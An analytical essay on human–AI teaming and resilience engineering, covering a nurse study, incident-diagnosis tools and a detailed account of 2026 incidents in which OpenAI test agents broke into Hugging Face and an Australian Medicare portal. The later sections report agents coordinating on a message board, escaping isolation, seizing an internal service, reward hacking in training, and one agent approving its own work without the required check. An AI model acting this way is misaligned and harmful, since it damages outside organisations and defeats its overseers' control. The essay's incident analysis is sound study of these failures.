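He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how thoroughly people review code, and decide in advance which changes can be merged without a human reading them. This is like a hospital working out in the morning which patients could move, before the beds run out. The results from Yang and colleagues suggest keeping human readers on large, mixed changes and on code that affects much of the rest of the project.

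## Nurses and engineers working with AI advice

A nurse watching several patients, or an engineer whose service has just gone down, may have only minutes to decide whether an AI's advice is right, whereas a programmer can usually leave an AI reviewer's comment until later. Advice adds to the nurse's or engineer's capacity for manoeuvre if it lets them handle a hard case with attention to spare, but checking it or undoing actions based on it uses up that capacity.

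### Ten patients and a red bar

Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and Woods measured how AI advice affected nurses' judgment in a study published in npj Digital Medicine in June 2025. They recruited 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants acted as nurses monitoring patients remotely, and each worked through ten cases drawn from real intensive care patients. They saw each patient's vital signs, laboratory results and personal details, then rated their concern on a scale that went up to 10. Good performance meant rating concern high for patients in an emergency and low for the others.

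Sometimes they saw only the patient's data. In other cases an algorithm added a prediction (shown as the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care), annotations pointing out the relevant data, or both.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the researchers' main results. Participants did 53 to 67 percent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading.

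A loss can exceed 100 percent because the researchers compared each change with the gap between the ratings that nurses without AI gave to emergencies and to other cases. Suppose these nurses rate emergency patients 7 on average and other patients 4. A loss of 100 percent is then a shift of 3 points, so an emergency patient gets the 4 that other patients would normally get.

Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even though they sometimes highlighted data that did not support the prediction and so might have protected people from bad ones. Rayo told Ohio State University that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of predictions but weaker, so they did less harm when the algorithm was wrong and helped less when it was right.

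The nurses and the algorithm had different strengths. The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses without AI found easy, so a team that always followed whichever was right would have done better than either alone. But follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell when the predictions were right. As a result, misleading predictions led nurses to misjudge patients they would have judged correctly by themselves.

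An average can hide this damage. The midpoints of the two ranges are a gain of 60 percent and a loss of 108 percent. If every prediction has one of these two effects and one in ten misleads, nurses still do 43 percent better on average. The average turns negative only when more than about 36 percent of predictions mislead. A hospital might reasonably buy such a tool, but it would need to know which patients would be worse off, because overlooking an emergency usually does more harm than checking a stable patient twice.

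The study has many participants but only ten patients, so the most extreme results come from very few cases. Participants could not walk to the bedside or ask a colleague. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical training, but the study included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to show whether experienced nurses resist bad advice better than students do.

Results from working hospitals can look much better. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports on an early-warning system called CONCERN. Compared with patients who had usual care, those it monitored stayed in hospital more than half a day less on average and had a 7.5 percent lower risk of sepsis. These outcomes for real patients matter more than ratings in a simulation, but they do not contradict the nurse study, since patients can do better on average while a few do worse.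 CONCERN's patients were also about 25 percent more likely to move to intensive care. The earlier warnings may have helped them, but the extra transfers also filled beds in a unit that is often short of them.

### Testing people and machines together

The nurse study used *joint activity testing*, a method that Rayo's laboratory at Ohio State began developing in 2020. A tester collects cases that range from easy to very hard, including some on which the machine does badly. People work through the cases with and without the machine, and the tester plots their joint performance with the machine against case difficulty. Morey and Rayo write in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that they designed the method to help predict how a team will respond to untested situations.

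Suppose a team with one tool scores 90, 88, 85 and 80 as its cases get harder, and a team with another tool scores 99, 98, 95 and 55. The second team has the higher average, 87 against 86, but its score collapses on the hardest case, while the first team's falls slowly. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* presents the method as a way to quantify this kind of brittleness, and the theory of graceful extensibility badly needs such a measure.

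Test results still can't reliably predict how a team will perform on cases harder than those tested. The first team's performance might collapse on a case only slightly harder. Difficulty is also hard to put on one scale, because some of the algorithm's worst cases were easy for nurses. Testers therefore have to vary how hard a case is for people separately from how wrong the algorithm is.

According to CSEL's *Joint Activity Testing*, the laboratory had used the method in four domains by October 2021, though most of its projects have had only 20 to 30 participants. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) called related ways of testing resilience promising but in need of more validation. Validation would mean testing several teams, following them at work, and checking whether the teams with the steepest curves cope worst with real surprises. The method's developers acknowledge that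 it is slow, expensive and dependent on expert testers. Checking an algorithm alone is much cheaper, but it would have missed the harm in the nurse study.

### The ironies of automation and AI

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained decades earlier, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), why people find it hard to supervise a machine that usually works. She wrote mainly about industrial plants. An irony in her sense is a solution that makes a problem worse (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024, *The ironies of 'human factors'*).

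Her argument begins with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, often including emergencies. But skills fade without use, and an operator who has spent months watching a machine may be clumsy when taking over. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job requires more skill than usual.

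The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over because of an alarm doesn't have that time. On-call engineers have the same problem when automatic repairs have changed a system before anyone wakes them, and so do pilots when an autopilot suddenly hands back control.

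Asking people to watch the machine more closely does not solve this. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when little happened. Companies install computers because the computers decide faster or consider more factors than a person can, so nobody can check each decision as it happens. And in one study she cites, operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

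Written procedures do not help with a fault that their writers did not foresee. Managers train operators to follow instructions, then rely on their intelligence when the instructions do not cover a problem. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, extended the argument to AI in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). Her five ironies, in simpler words, are:

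1. AI is still not very intelligent, and copes badly with situations unlike its training data.
2. The more intelligent and adaptive an AI is, the less people understand it.
3. The more capable it is, the worse people become at making up for its shortcomings.
4. The more intelligent it is, the harder its limits and biases are to see.
5. The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to judge how far to trust it.

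The first of Endsley's five paradoxes describes the AI of 2023 and is now the most out of date. The other four are about people, and if she is right, they grow stronger as AI improves. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, she said that people find it especially hard to concentrate when monitoring an AI that is working well.

An experiment with recruiters supports her third irony. Harvard D3, a research institute, reports that recruiters with a visibly flawed AI spent longer on each application and checked the AI's claims, while those with a better AI worked faster and left more to it. A person may therefore be less likely to catch each mistake a better AI makes, though decisions are not necessarily worse overall, since the AI also makes fewer mistakes.

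Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two forms of over-reliance. Some people follow a machine without looking at readily available contrary evidence, while others see the evidence and follow the machine anyway. In the nurse study the evidence was on the screen, but the ratings do not show which nurses noticed it. A clearer display may help people who missed the evidence, but it will do little for people who saw it and trusted the machine more than themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest tools that add "epistemic friction", meaning obstacles that make users think before they accept an answer.

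Skill loss happens more slowly and is harder to measure. Kevin Crowston, a researcher who studies how programmers learn, told Scientific American that people can perform well by borrowing skills from AI without developing those skills themselves. This saves effort until the AI fails or gives bad advice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift. The Wharton business school's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* similarly proposes taking AI away from staff periodically so that they stay in practice.

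### Stories from incident responders

Software engineers have begun to collect cases of these problems. J. Paul Reed, who manages incident response at the company Chime, described several in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a conference talk that InfoQ published in May 2026. He had gathered them from people who handle incidents.

In one case, a programmer asked Anthropic's Claude to prepare a text for translation and to check with the programmer before changing the wording. Claude passed the work to a second AI agent and then approved the result itself instead of asking the programmer.

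Another began when a company was moving a service from the programming language Java to Go. The Go version failed to label some data, which caused an incident. The responders did not know Go, so they asked an AI to translate the missing feature. They forgot to ask for tests, and the AI wrote none. They also struggled to review the code, and the person who had written the service had left. The new code caused a second incident and days of cleanup. Reed thinks the AI's code probably made the incident two to three times longer, but says he cannot prove it.

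An AI assistant caused a smaller nuisance during an incident. Someone had just written in a chat channel that two colleagues were away and would be back by 7:40. Without being asked, the assistant searched the company's records and privately told one of them that both were away and should be back soon.

People who meet to discuss incidents naturally tell stories about what went wrong, so these practitioners' accounts do not show how often AI shortened or prevented an incident. But the story about Go illustrates how AI can make a team look more capable than it is. The responders could produce Go code, so the incident coordinator had no obvious sign that nobody on the team could read it. Reed believes the coordinator would have found a Go programmer if they had known. He asks engineers to tell the coordinator whenever they use AI during an incident and what they use it for.

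Reed also doubts that AI can write useful incident reviews, because it summarises what people recorded, while a good investigator looks for what they did not notice. He mentions an incident that happened because somebody had come back from holiday, which he thinks an AI would not have known to ask about. This may become less of a problem as companies give AI access to more of their records, except for facts that nobody wrote down.

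### Faster diagnosis at Meta and Kuaishou

Larger samples from two companies are more favourable to AI. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that investigates the causes of incidents. The system gathers data, compares possible explanations and links its claims to evidence, but leaves repairs to people. Meta has used it in several thousand incidents, including several hundred serious ones.

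Incidents handled with Diviner's help took about 52 percent less time to go from detection to mitigation, when engineers get the harm under control. Half of its investigations produced a first useful hypothesis within seven minutes. It identified the exact cause in 45 percent of the cases that Meta scored, and gave a useful direction in 60 percent. An incomplete answer can still save time by ruling out part of the system.

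Responders saved much less effort than time. Their estimated work before mitigation fell by about 15 percent. If both figures describe the same incidents, responders did 85 percent of the work in 48 percent of the time, or nearly 1.8 times as much work per minute. Faster diagnosis frees them sooner for the next incident, but it may leave them with less spare attention during the current one.

Meta's comparison is observational. Ghosh and colleagues found that the typical time to mitigation differs more than tenfold between causes of incidents, so even a modest change in the mix of causes could shift the average. They also warn that a plausible but unsupported answer can delay a repair, while an AI that reports finding nothing leaves the engineer free to keep looking. Diviner therefore treats a failed search differently from a search that found no fault.

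Engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, report an even larger gain in *KRCA* (2026). Finding the cause of a failure took about 52 minutes on average before they introduced the KRCA system in October 2025, and 11.8 minutes over the next six months. The system correctly identified both the failing service and the type of failure in 82 percent of 483 emergency incidents.

This is a before-and-after comparison by the company that built the system, and other improvements in the same months may have contributed. It also measures the time to find the cause, not the time to restore the service. The average does not show how engineers fared when the system was wrong. In one failure they describe, diagnosis took about five minutes. If every correct diagnosis took that long and the same 82 percent success rate applied, the remaining cases would have averaged about 43 minutes. These figures don't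 show whether the wrong answers slowed the engineers down or those cases were harder.

The system made mistakes mainly because some services lacked the monitoring data it needed or because several spreading faults happened at once. Both are common in large outages, when people most need help. AI advice seems to have given Kuaishou's engineers more capacity on most days, but it was less dependable when several faults occurred together.

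*KRCA* also includes a test on 300 past failures, which shows how much depends on the way engineers build a system around a model:

| System | AI models | Named the right service first |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% |
| RCA-Agent, an earlier diagnostic system | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57% |
| KRCA | MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V3 | 70% |
| KRCA | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 | 77% |
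| KRCA | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 | 88% |

Stronger models did better within the same design, but Kuaishou's design with the weakest pair of models still beat the earlier system with Claude Opus 4.6. Kuaishou's design narrows the search to a few suspect services before it runs the language models, while the other systems often ran out of room or crashed when more than 100 services showed faults.

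Engineers may also be better able than the nurses were to use an explanation. *Log-Insight* (2026) describes a diagnostic tool whose reports list the evidence for each suspicion, such as a server address that appears in 15.3 percent of the error records and in none of the successful ones. An engineer can check such a figure against the original records in under 30 seconds. The annotations shown to the nurses pointed to data but gave them no separate way to test the prediction. Engineers told the tool's developers that they valued being able to check, but this does not show that they catch more of the tool's errors.

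### A fair test with current models

Evidence about how often AI is wrong goes out of date quickly. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which the best model found the cause of only about 11 percent of failures. Kuaishou's results come from different failures, so the two scores are not directly comparable, but the older score doesn't show what AI can do now. A July 2025 study by the research nonprofit METR, cited by AI Frontiers, may also be out of date. Software developers in that study took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of the time, but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Developers might still misjudge how much AI helps them even when newer tools no longer slow them down.

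The nurse study's findings depend less on the generation of AI because the study examined what people do when a prediction is wrong. Better algorithms will mislead nurses less often, but nothing in the results suggests that nurses will get better at noticing wrong predictions. The opposite mistake, overruling correct advice, also matters more as AI improves. According to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI would alone. If the AI is right in 95 cases out of 100, a person who overrules it in ten chosen at random will usually turn nine or ten right answers into wrong ones.

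*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of programmers repairing security flaws, offers a suitable design for a test. Each participant works on two problems alone and two with AI, with 30 minutes per problem, and the group as a whole attempts every problem both ways. This separates the effect of the AI from each person's skill and each problem's difficulty, which the company figures cannot do. A version for incidents would need current models, realistic outages, some cases with several faults at once, and a condition in which the AI works alone.

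Researchers should report results separately for cases where the AI was right, partly right and wrong. Besides recovery time, they could record how long participants followed a false lead and whether participants could still deal with a second fault midway. The second fault would test their capacity for manoeuvre directly. A session without AI some months later would show whether participants had lost skill.

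The hardest part would be keeping the AI's errors realistically rare. If a model is wrong in one incident out of twenty, a test with 100 incidents will include only about five errors, too few to learn much from. Testers could add more cases where the model fails, but participants who see it fail repeatedly will start checking everything, as the recruiters with the flawed AI did. A better test would give each person a long run of good advice before a single wrong answer, and would need many participants because each would see only one error.

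## AI agents in 2026: how long it took to notice and respond

A nurse can reject an AI's advice before anyone acts on it, but an AI agent acts by itself, so people may only find out later what it did. In June and July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the computers of two other organisations. Both times the agents were taking internal tests, nobody had told them to break in, and the barriers that should have stopped them failed.

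The lag in each case includes the time people needed to notice the break-in, attribute it to a culprit, decide what to do, and inform others who needed to know. This division applies Woods's idea of lag. The published accounts of the two incidents do not use his theory or sort the delays this way.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents attacked it during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. The test ran with some safeguards switched off, to show the models' full ability, in an environment that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet. OpenAI published this timeline in its technical report of August 2026:

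| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training posts the first request to other agents on an improvised message board |
| About May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using the board, and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | An internal service has failed under the agents' activity; responders find that agents had taken control of it, shut it down and start closing the gaps they know of |
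| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| July 23–25 | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models involved, then stops all training and use of the main one |

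METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the scale of the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

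The messages came at about nine a minute for five days. A person reading one every ten seconds would need eight days without sleep to read them all. METR had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable.

OpenAI did not stop the attack. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last hostile action came on July 13, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. Many of the agents' runs had also ended early on July 12, for reasons METR does not know.

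Hugging Face's timeline starts on July 9, two days before OpenAI says the break-in happened. The companies may be counting from different events, such as the first probe and the first successful entry. The dates of OpenAI's earlier warnings and of its response have less outside support, because METR did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident.

### The Medicare portal

The other break-in happened three weeks earlier, but OpenAI found it later. On June 18 an agent was researching public spending on medicine when it broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the site had refused the agent some information. The agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

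OpenAI discovered the break-in in August, when it searched old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the break-in, in an e-mail to a mailbox for tips from the public. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports.

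Documents tabled in the Australian parliament on November 23 have since made these dates more precise. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts the access between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian eastern time, and the e-mail at 2:42 a.m. on September 10. Measured in the same time zone, the gap is just under 83 days. The figure of 84 days comes from subtracting an American date from an Australian one.

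Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian's reporting, says that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. But the documents show that the agency was already in discussions with OpenAI on September 19, three days after Australia's digital intelligence agency had made contact.

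Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that on November 10 the government released its review's 18 recommendations but not the findings, which might have settled the remaining questions. The public therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers corrected any dates.

### Where the time went

| Delay | Hugging Face attack | Medicare break-in |
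|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 8 days from the first known leak of Hugging Face's data to OpenAI's alert | About 54 days |
| Attributing | About a day after the alert | None, since OpenAI found it in its own records |
| Deciding | 22 days from the June alert to stopping the tests | 4 days from reading the e-mail to closing the portal |
| Informing | OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day | 29 days from OpenAI's record to its e-mail |

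Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. OpenAI's alert came on July 19, nearly six days after the attack had ended, and was triggered by different activity, which agents were carrying out inside OpenAI's own network. Without that activity, OpenAI might have had to learn of its role from Hugging Face.

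OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI to monitor agents' reasoning and actions. It says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack, and METR did not check it. An alert alone would not have been enough, because people who received alerts in June and early July let the tests continue or resume.

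OpenAI had a record of what the agent did in the Medicare break-in but did not find it for almost eight weeks. Its search covered billions of runs, so only automatic screening could have found the break-in much sooner. The portal's owner could also have noticed, but it learned of the break-in from OpenAI's e-mail.

Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had attacked it but was slow to find out whose they were. On July 17 OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored and warned the company. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. If the two companies had compared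 technical evidence on July 17, they might have made the connection up to three days sooner.

The most damaging delay in the Hugging Face case was in deciding to stop the tests. OpenAI does not explain why on-call staff let the test continue on June 27. Agents in a cybersecurity test are supposed to probe computers, so the alert may have looked like part of the exercise. The responders identified the message board that day, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the board and of what the agents' communication meant. Managers therefore restarted the tests without this information.

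Clear authority to stop would have helped, as it would have at Knight Capital. OpenAI now plans to specify who may pause an activity, and it has set two time limits. Its monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff paged for a serious alert cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. Like NASA's rule on In-Flight Anomalies, this makes stopping the default, but it will work only if people under pressure do not relabel the problem.

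The speed of the attack shows why the limits are so short. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. On July 19, OpenAI began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. With the same response time, an alert would have had to come within about the first seven and a half hours to prevent the full takeover. With a one-hour response, it could have come almost twelve hours into the attack.

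Informing others took longest in the Medicare case. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by August 12 but did not write to the government for another 29 days. The company attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", and later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. During those 29 days, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

The government then added its own delays. Services Australia did not see the e-mail for almost 36 hours, and a weekend followed. It closed the portal on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident on September 19. But of the roughly 88 days between the break-in and when the portal closed, about 61 percent passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, another 33 percent before it sent the e-mail, and only 6 percent after that. A call to the national cybersecurity authorities would have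 saved a few days, and a deadline for preliminary notice could have saved weeks.

The Australian review recommends that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of such incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation does not yet create a duty to report. With a deadline, some early reports would be wrong, so the rule would need to let companies correct them without penalty.

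### What the pauses cost

OpenAI's technical report does not estimate the losses from the July shutdowns. Stopping the main research model did not affect customers, because it was never meant for release and only a small number of staff used it. OpenAI lost research time. It also lost information about safety, because it uses the cybersecurity test to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. A long pause in such tests could leave a company knowing less about the models it is about to sell.

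An earlier pause would probably have been less disruptive. The interruption after July 5 held up cybersecurity tests for about two days. Stopping on June 27 would have delayed a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. In resilience engineering, that decision would have been a sacrifice judgment.

That choice was harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts were false alarms, and a company that stopped all its work for each one might get little done. The testing time lost depends on how much work each alarm stops. If 20 alarms a week each pause one test for an hour, the company loses 20 hours of testing. If each alarm pauses a hundred tests, it loses 2,000. OpenAI says it is building tools to halt work by agent or by type of test, which would reduce the time lost to each false alarm and so make it easier for staff to pause early.

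### Slow response, or bad security and training?

OpenAI puts more weight on causes other than slowness. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the Hugging Face attack was as much a failure of alignment (making models act as their developers intend) as of security. Its security controls did not back one another up well enough, and its training had rewarded some of the behaviour behind the attack. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it found a way to copy the original and was rewarded. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common as training continued.

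The test then gave agents a reason to cheat. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. METR also found that agents joined the attack even though their reasoning acknowledged that it was outside their assigned task, so better information about the task's limits would not have stopped them. The literal-minded automation on the 737 MAX, by contrast, acted on a false sensor reading.

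The events of early July support this explanation. OpenAI shut down the compromised service on the day it discovered the problem, and it closed the gaps it knew about, but the agents were back on the internet within two days of the service's return. Responding faster in the same way would only have led to the next gap sooner.

Other observers emphasise the response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security consultancy IANS, comes close to diagnosing lag without using resilience engineering's terms.

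Both explanations fit the Hugging Face attack, because people saw signs of trouble three times and could have kept the tests shut until they understood it. Lag explains less about how the Medicare break-in happened. The agent was supposed to use the internet, and it got into the portal within about an hour, before anyone was likely to step in. Better training or a more secure portal might have prevented the break-in, while a faster response could only have shortened the time the flaw stayed open.

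Training is unlikely to eliminate the need for a fast response. OpenAI reports that in early experiments, the instructions and controls it uses in its products cut the agents' tendency to break into systems more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold cut in the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would have left seven. Those seven might have achieved much less, since the attack depended on agents sharing what they found, but somebody would still have had to notice and stop them.

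## What resilience engineering prescribes for AI, and whether it carries over

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI planned clearer rules and better tools for halting its agents. In 2025, Woods had recommended work on this problem as one of five directions for designing AI agents that cooperate with people when something goes wrong. His slides present the five as an alternative to the current course, which he says is "racing toward safety and systems engineering malpractice".

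### The second gold rush

In an interview with No Way Out, Woods called the current AI boom the "second AI gold rush". (The interview's page is dated March 2025, but he mentions the Guadalupe River floods in Texas, which happened that July.) During the first, in the early 1980s, promoters promised a universal machine model of thinking that would replace people. He hears the same promise now and jokes that the only change is the extra letter in AGI (artificial general intelligence).

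He accepts that the algorithms are new and give people real new abilities. But he objects that forecasters extrapolate linearly from the first benefits and leave out the new uses, dependencies and conflicts that his theory predicts.

Woods's example is electricity in Texas. Companies that mine cryptocurrency use a lot of power, and the state pays them to stop when extreme weather strains the grid, so they profit from such weather. Woods expects AI data centres to cause similar conflicts. In a heat wave, someone may have to decide whether homes, banks or AI computers lose power first. But a large customer that will switch off on request, as a hospital cannot, also gives the grid capacity for manoeuvre. Whether data centres make the grid more brittle therefore depends partly on whether grid operators can turn them off.

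Woods also fears that "slop", the mass of unreliable material that AI produces, will leave people without basic information they can rely on. He once studied control-room staff who knew that some of their instruments were wrong but not which ones, and the uncertainty left them unable to act decisively. People who cope well in such conditions go back to the most basic information they can rely on and work out the situation again from there.

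He called mistakes "endemic" to the algorithms behind language models. Models have come to err less often since he spoke, as the rising scores of AI code reviewers in 2026 show. But his worry about trust depends more on whether people can check an answer quickly than on how often models err. Engineers can check quickly when a diagnostic tool links each claim to the original records.

The charge of malpractice requires a standard that engineers are failing to meet. Woods says his own methods are immature, so they cannot be that standard. Nancy Leveson, the MIT safety engineer who co-edited the field's founding volume and has since become one of its critics, offers a better one. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) writes that most industries would consider it foolish, and even malpractice, not to take proactive measures against known or easily knowable losses. By that test, a company is at fault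 if it runs powerful agents with no rule for stopping them, but not if it has merely failed to adopt a prototype display from Woods's laboratory.

### Five directions for people who deploy AI

Woods writes about networks of people and software agents in general. The middle column below translates his directions into steps a company could take.

| Direction | What a company could do | Who has tried it |
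|---|---|---|
| Study automation's part in incidents | Record what each agent did, what information it had, and what staff believed at the time | Aviation researchers, on eighteen past events |
| Manage which agents do what | List all running agents and their permissions, and name people who can restrict them | Pilots, with little support from their equipment |
| Show what agents will do next | Display planned actions and what would change them | Woods's group, with custom-made examples |
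| Act before saturation | Start fewer agents when the people supervising them have little attention to spare | Researchers with a simulated flight controller, and some digital services |
| Test people and machines together | Disrupt a shared task and see whether the team recovers | Researchers, mostly with small groups such as nurses using an AI adviser |

Incident studies should go further than finding the broken part. Every system has weak components, because its builders had limited money and had to make trade-offs, so an investigator who looks for a weak component will always find one. Woods uses the term "component substitution fallacy" for stopping there, replacing the part and assuming that the system is now sound. With AI agents, the equivalent would be to retrain the model without asking why an alert failed to stop the test.

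Managing agents includes knowing how to stop them safely. Woods told No Way Out about a spacewalk on which an astronaut nearly died. NASA's reserve of experts looked beyond the immediate cause and found that nobody had checked the procedures for ending a spacewalk early, even though ending one early is dangerous. Stopping an AI agent can be risky too. Halting one halfway through moving customer records to a new database may leave some records in both places and others in neither. For each kind of job, a company could decide in advance whether a stopped agent should finish its current step, undo it or freeze. The company could then rehearse the stop.

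The display of coming actions comes from questions airline pilots were asking in 1989: what is the automation doing, why, and what will it do next? Woods's group built a "What's Next Diagram" to answer the last question. They tried it on a go-around, in which a crew breaks off a landing and climbs away. Designers can run a scenario through the diagram and judge whether a crew could keep track of every change. Woods says the aircraft industry had little interest in such displays because an improvement had to "buy its way onto the airplane".

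An AI agent's next actions are harder to display than an autopilot's. An autopilot switches between modes that its designers defined, while an agent built on a language model works out its next step as it goes and may not follow the plan it has written. Separate software could block any action that is not in the displayed plan. The display would then reliably show the limits of what the agent can do, but the agent would have to wait for a new approval whenever circumstances changed.

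As an example of acting before saturation, suppose one supervisor can answer 10 questions an hour and each agent asks 2. Five agents would fill the supervisor's time. If a fault doubles the rate of questions, two agents ask 8 an hour and the supervisor copes, but three ask 12 and a backlog builds up. A company that wants to withstand such a fault should give each supervisor two agents, even though five looks more efficient.

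If supervisors help one another, the company can run more agents. Two supervisors with three agents each normally face 12 questions an hour between them. When a fault affects one group, the total rises to 18, which is within their joint limit of 20. If the same fault affects both groups, the total rises to 24, which is more than the two can handle even by helping each other.

Woods describes the last direction as testing how well agents coordinate when an event disrupts their work, and how well they resume that work while the effects linger. A tester might remove a data source mid-task, call the supervisor away, and then bring both back. The nurse study did not test this, because each participant judged one patient at a time with advice from one algorithm.

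None of the five directions is ready for general use, so a company that adopted them all today would partly be doing research. Woods says his field's techniques are less mature than the engineering that managers are used to, and that the field lacks good ways to apply them at scale. He compares their state to early aircraft design, when it was expensive to find out whether a shape would fly. He also says that his successes with senior leaders have not lasted, because the leaders leave or priorities change.

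### Do the theory's assumptions hold for AI?

The theory assumes that resources are finite and change is constant. In the No Way Out interview, Woods adds a third assumption, that other people keep adapting for their own advantage. All three hold for AI deployments. Computing power and electricity are limited. Models get worse with age because the world moves away from the data they were trained on, a problem called "concept drift". *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in its survey. Attackers also look for weaknesses in every new system.

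But the same three statements are also true of a bakery. They imply that an AI system has limits, which few people would deny, but not how suddenly it will fail at those limits or how much warning anyone will get. Both depend on quantities such as lag and spare capacity, some of which AI changes.

Copying is the clearest example. The team described earlier could handle 130 jobs a day, but help took five days to arrive, so the team had to ask for it at a load of 80. If a company can start another copy of an AI within a minute, it can wait until the load is almost 130. The new copy can also read the incident log without taking up overloaded colleagues' time. Much of the theory's advice to act early assumes that help is slow, so fast copying is a serious objection to it.

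One reply is that copies run on computers that others may want at the same time. An AI response team that depended on new machines in Northern Virginia would have been unavailable during Amazon's outage. This reply works for disasters that affect many organisations at once, but it is weak for an ordinary surge at one company.

Another reply is that nobody can copy the people who check AI's work, such as the overloaded code reviewers. Extra copies of an AI help only with work that needs no checking or that another AI can check well enough.

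Copies also share faults. Suppose an AI checker misses 20 percent of dangerous errors. If three checkers made their mistakes independently, all three would miss an error only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of the time, or 0.8 percent. Now suppose that half of the misses come from a blind spot that every copy has. All copies then miss 10 percent of errors for certain. Each copy misses one in nine of the rest, which keeps its total at 20 percent. Three copies together miss

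0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101,

or about 10 percent. A thousand copies would do no better than 10 percent. Using models from different developers helps only as far as their blind spots differ, which a company would have to measure.

The Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how similarly copies behave. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined in, far more than anyone would expect from 1,200 people hired separately. But about 500 did not, so what each agent had seen or been asked to do evidently mattered too.

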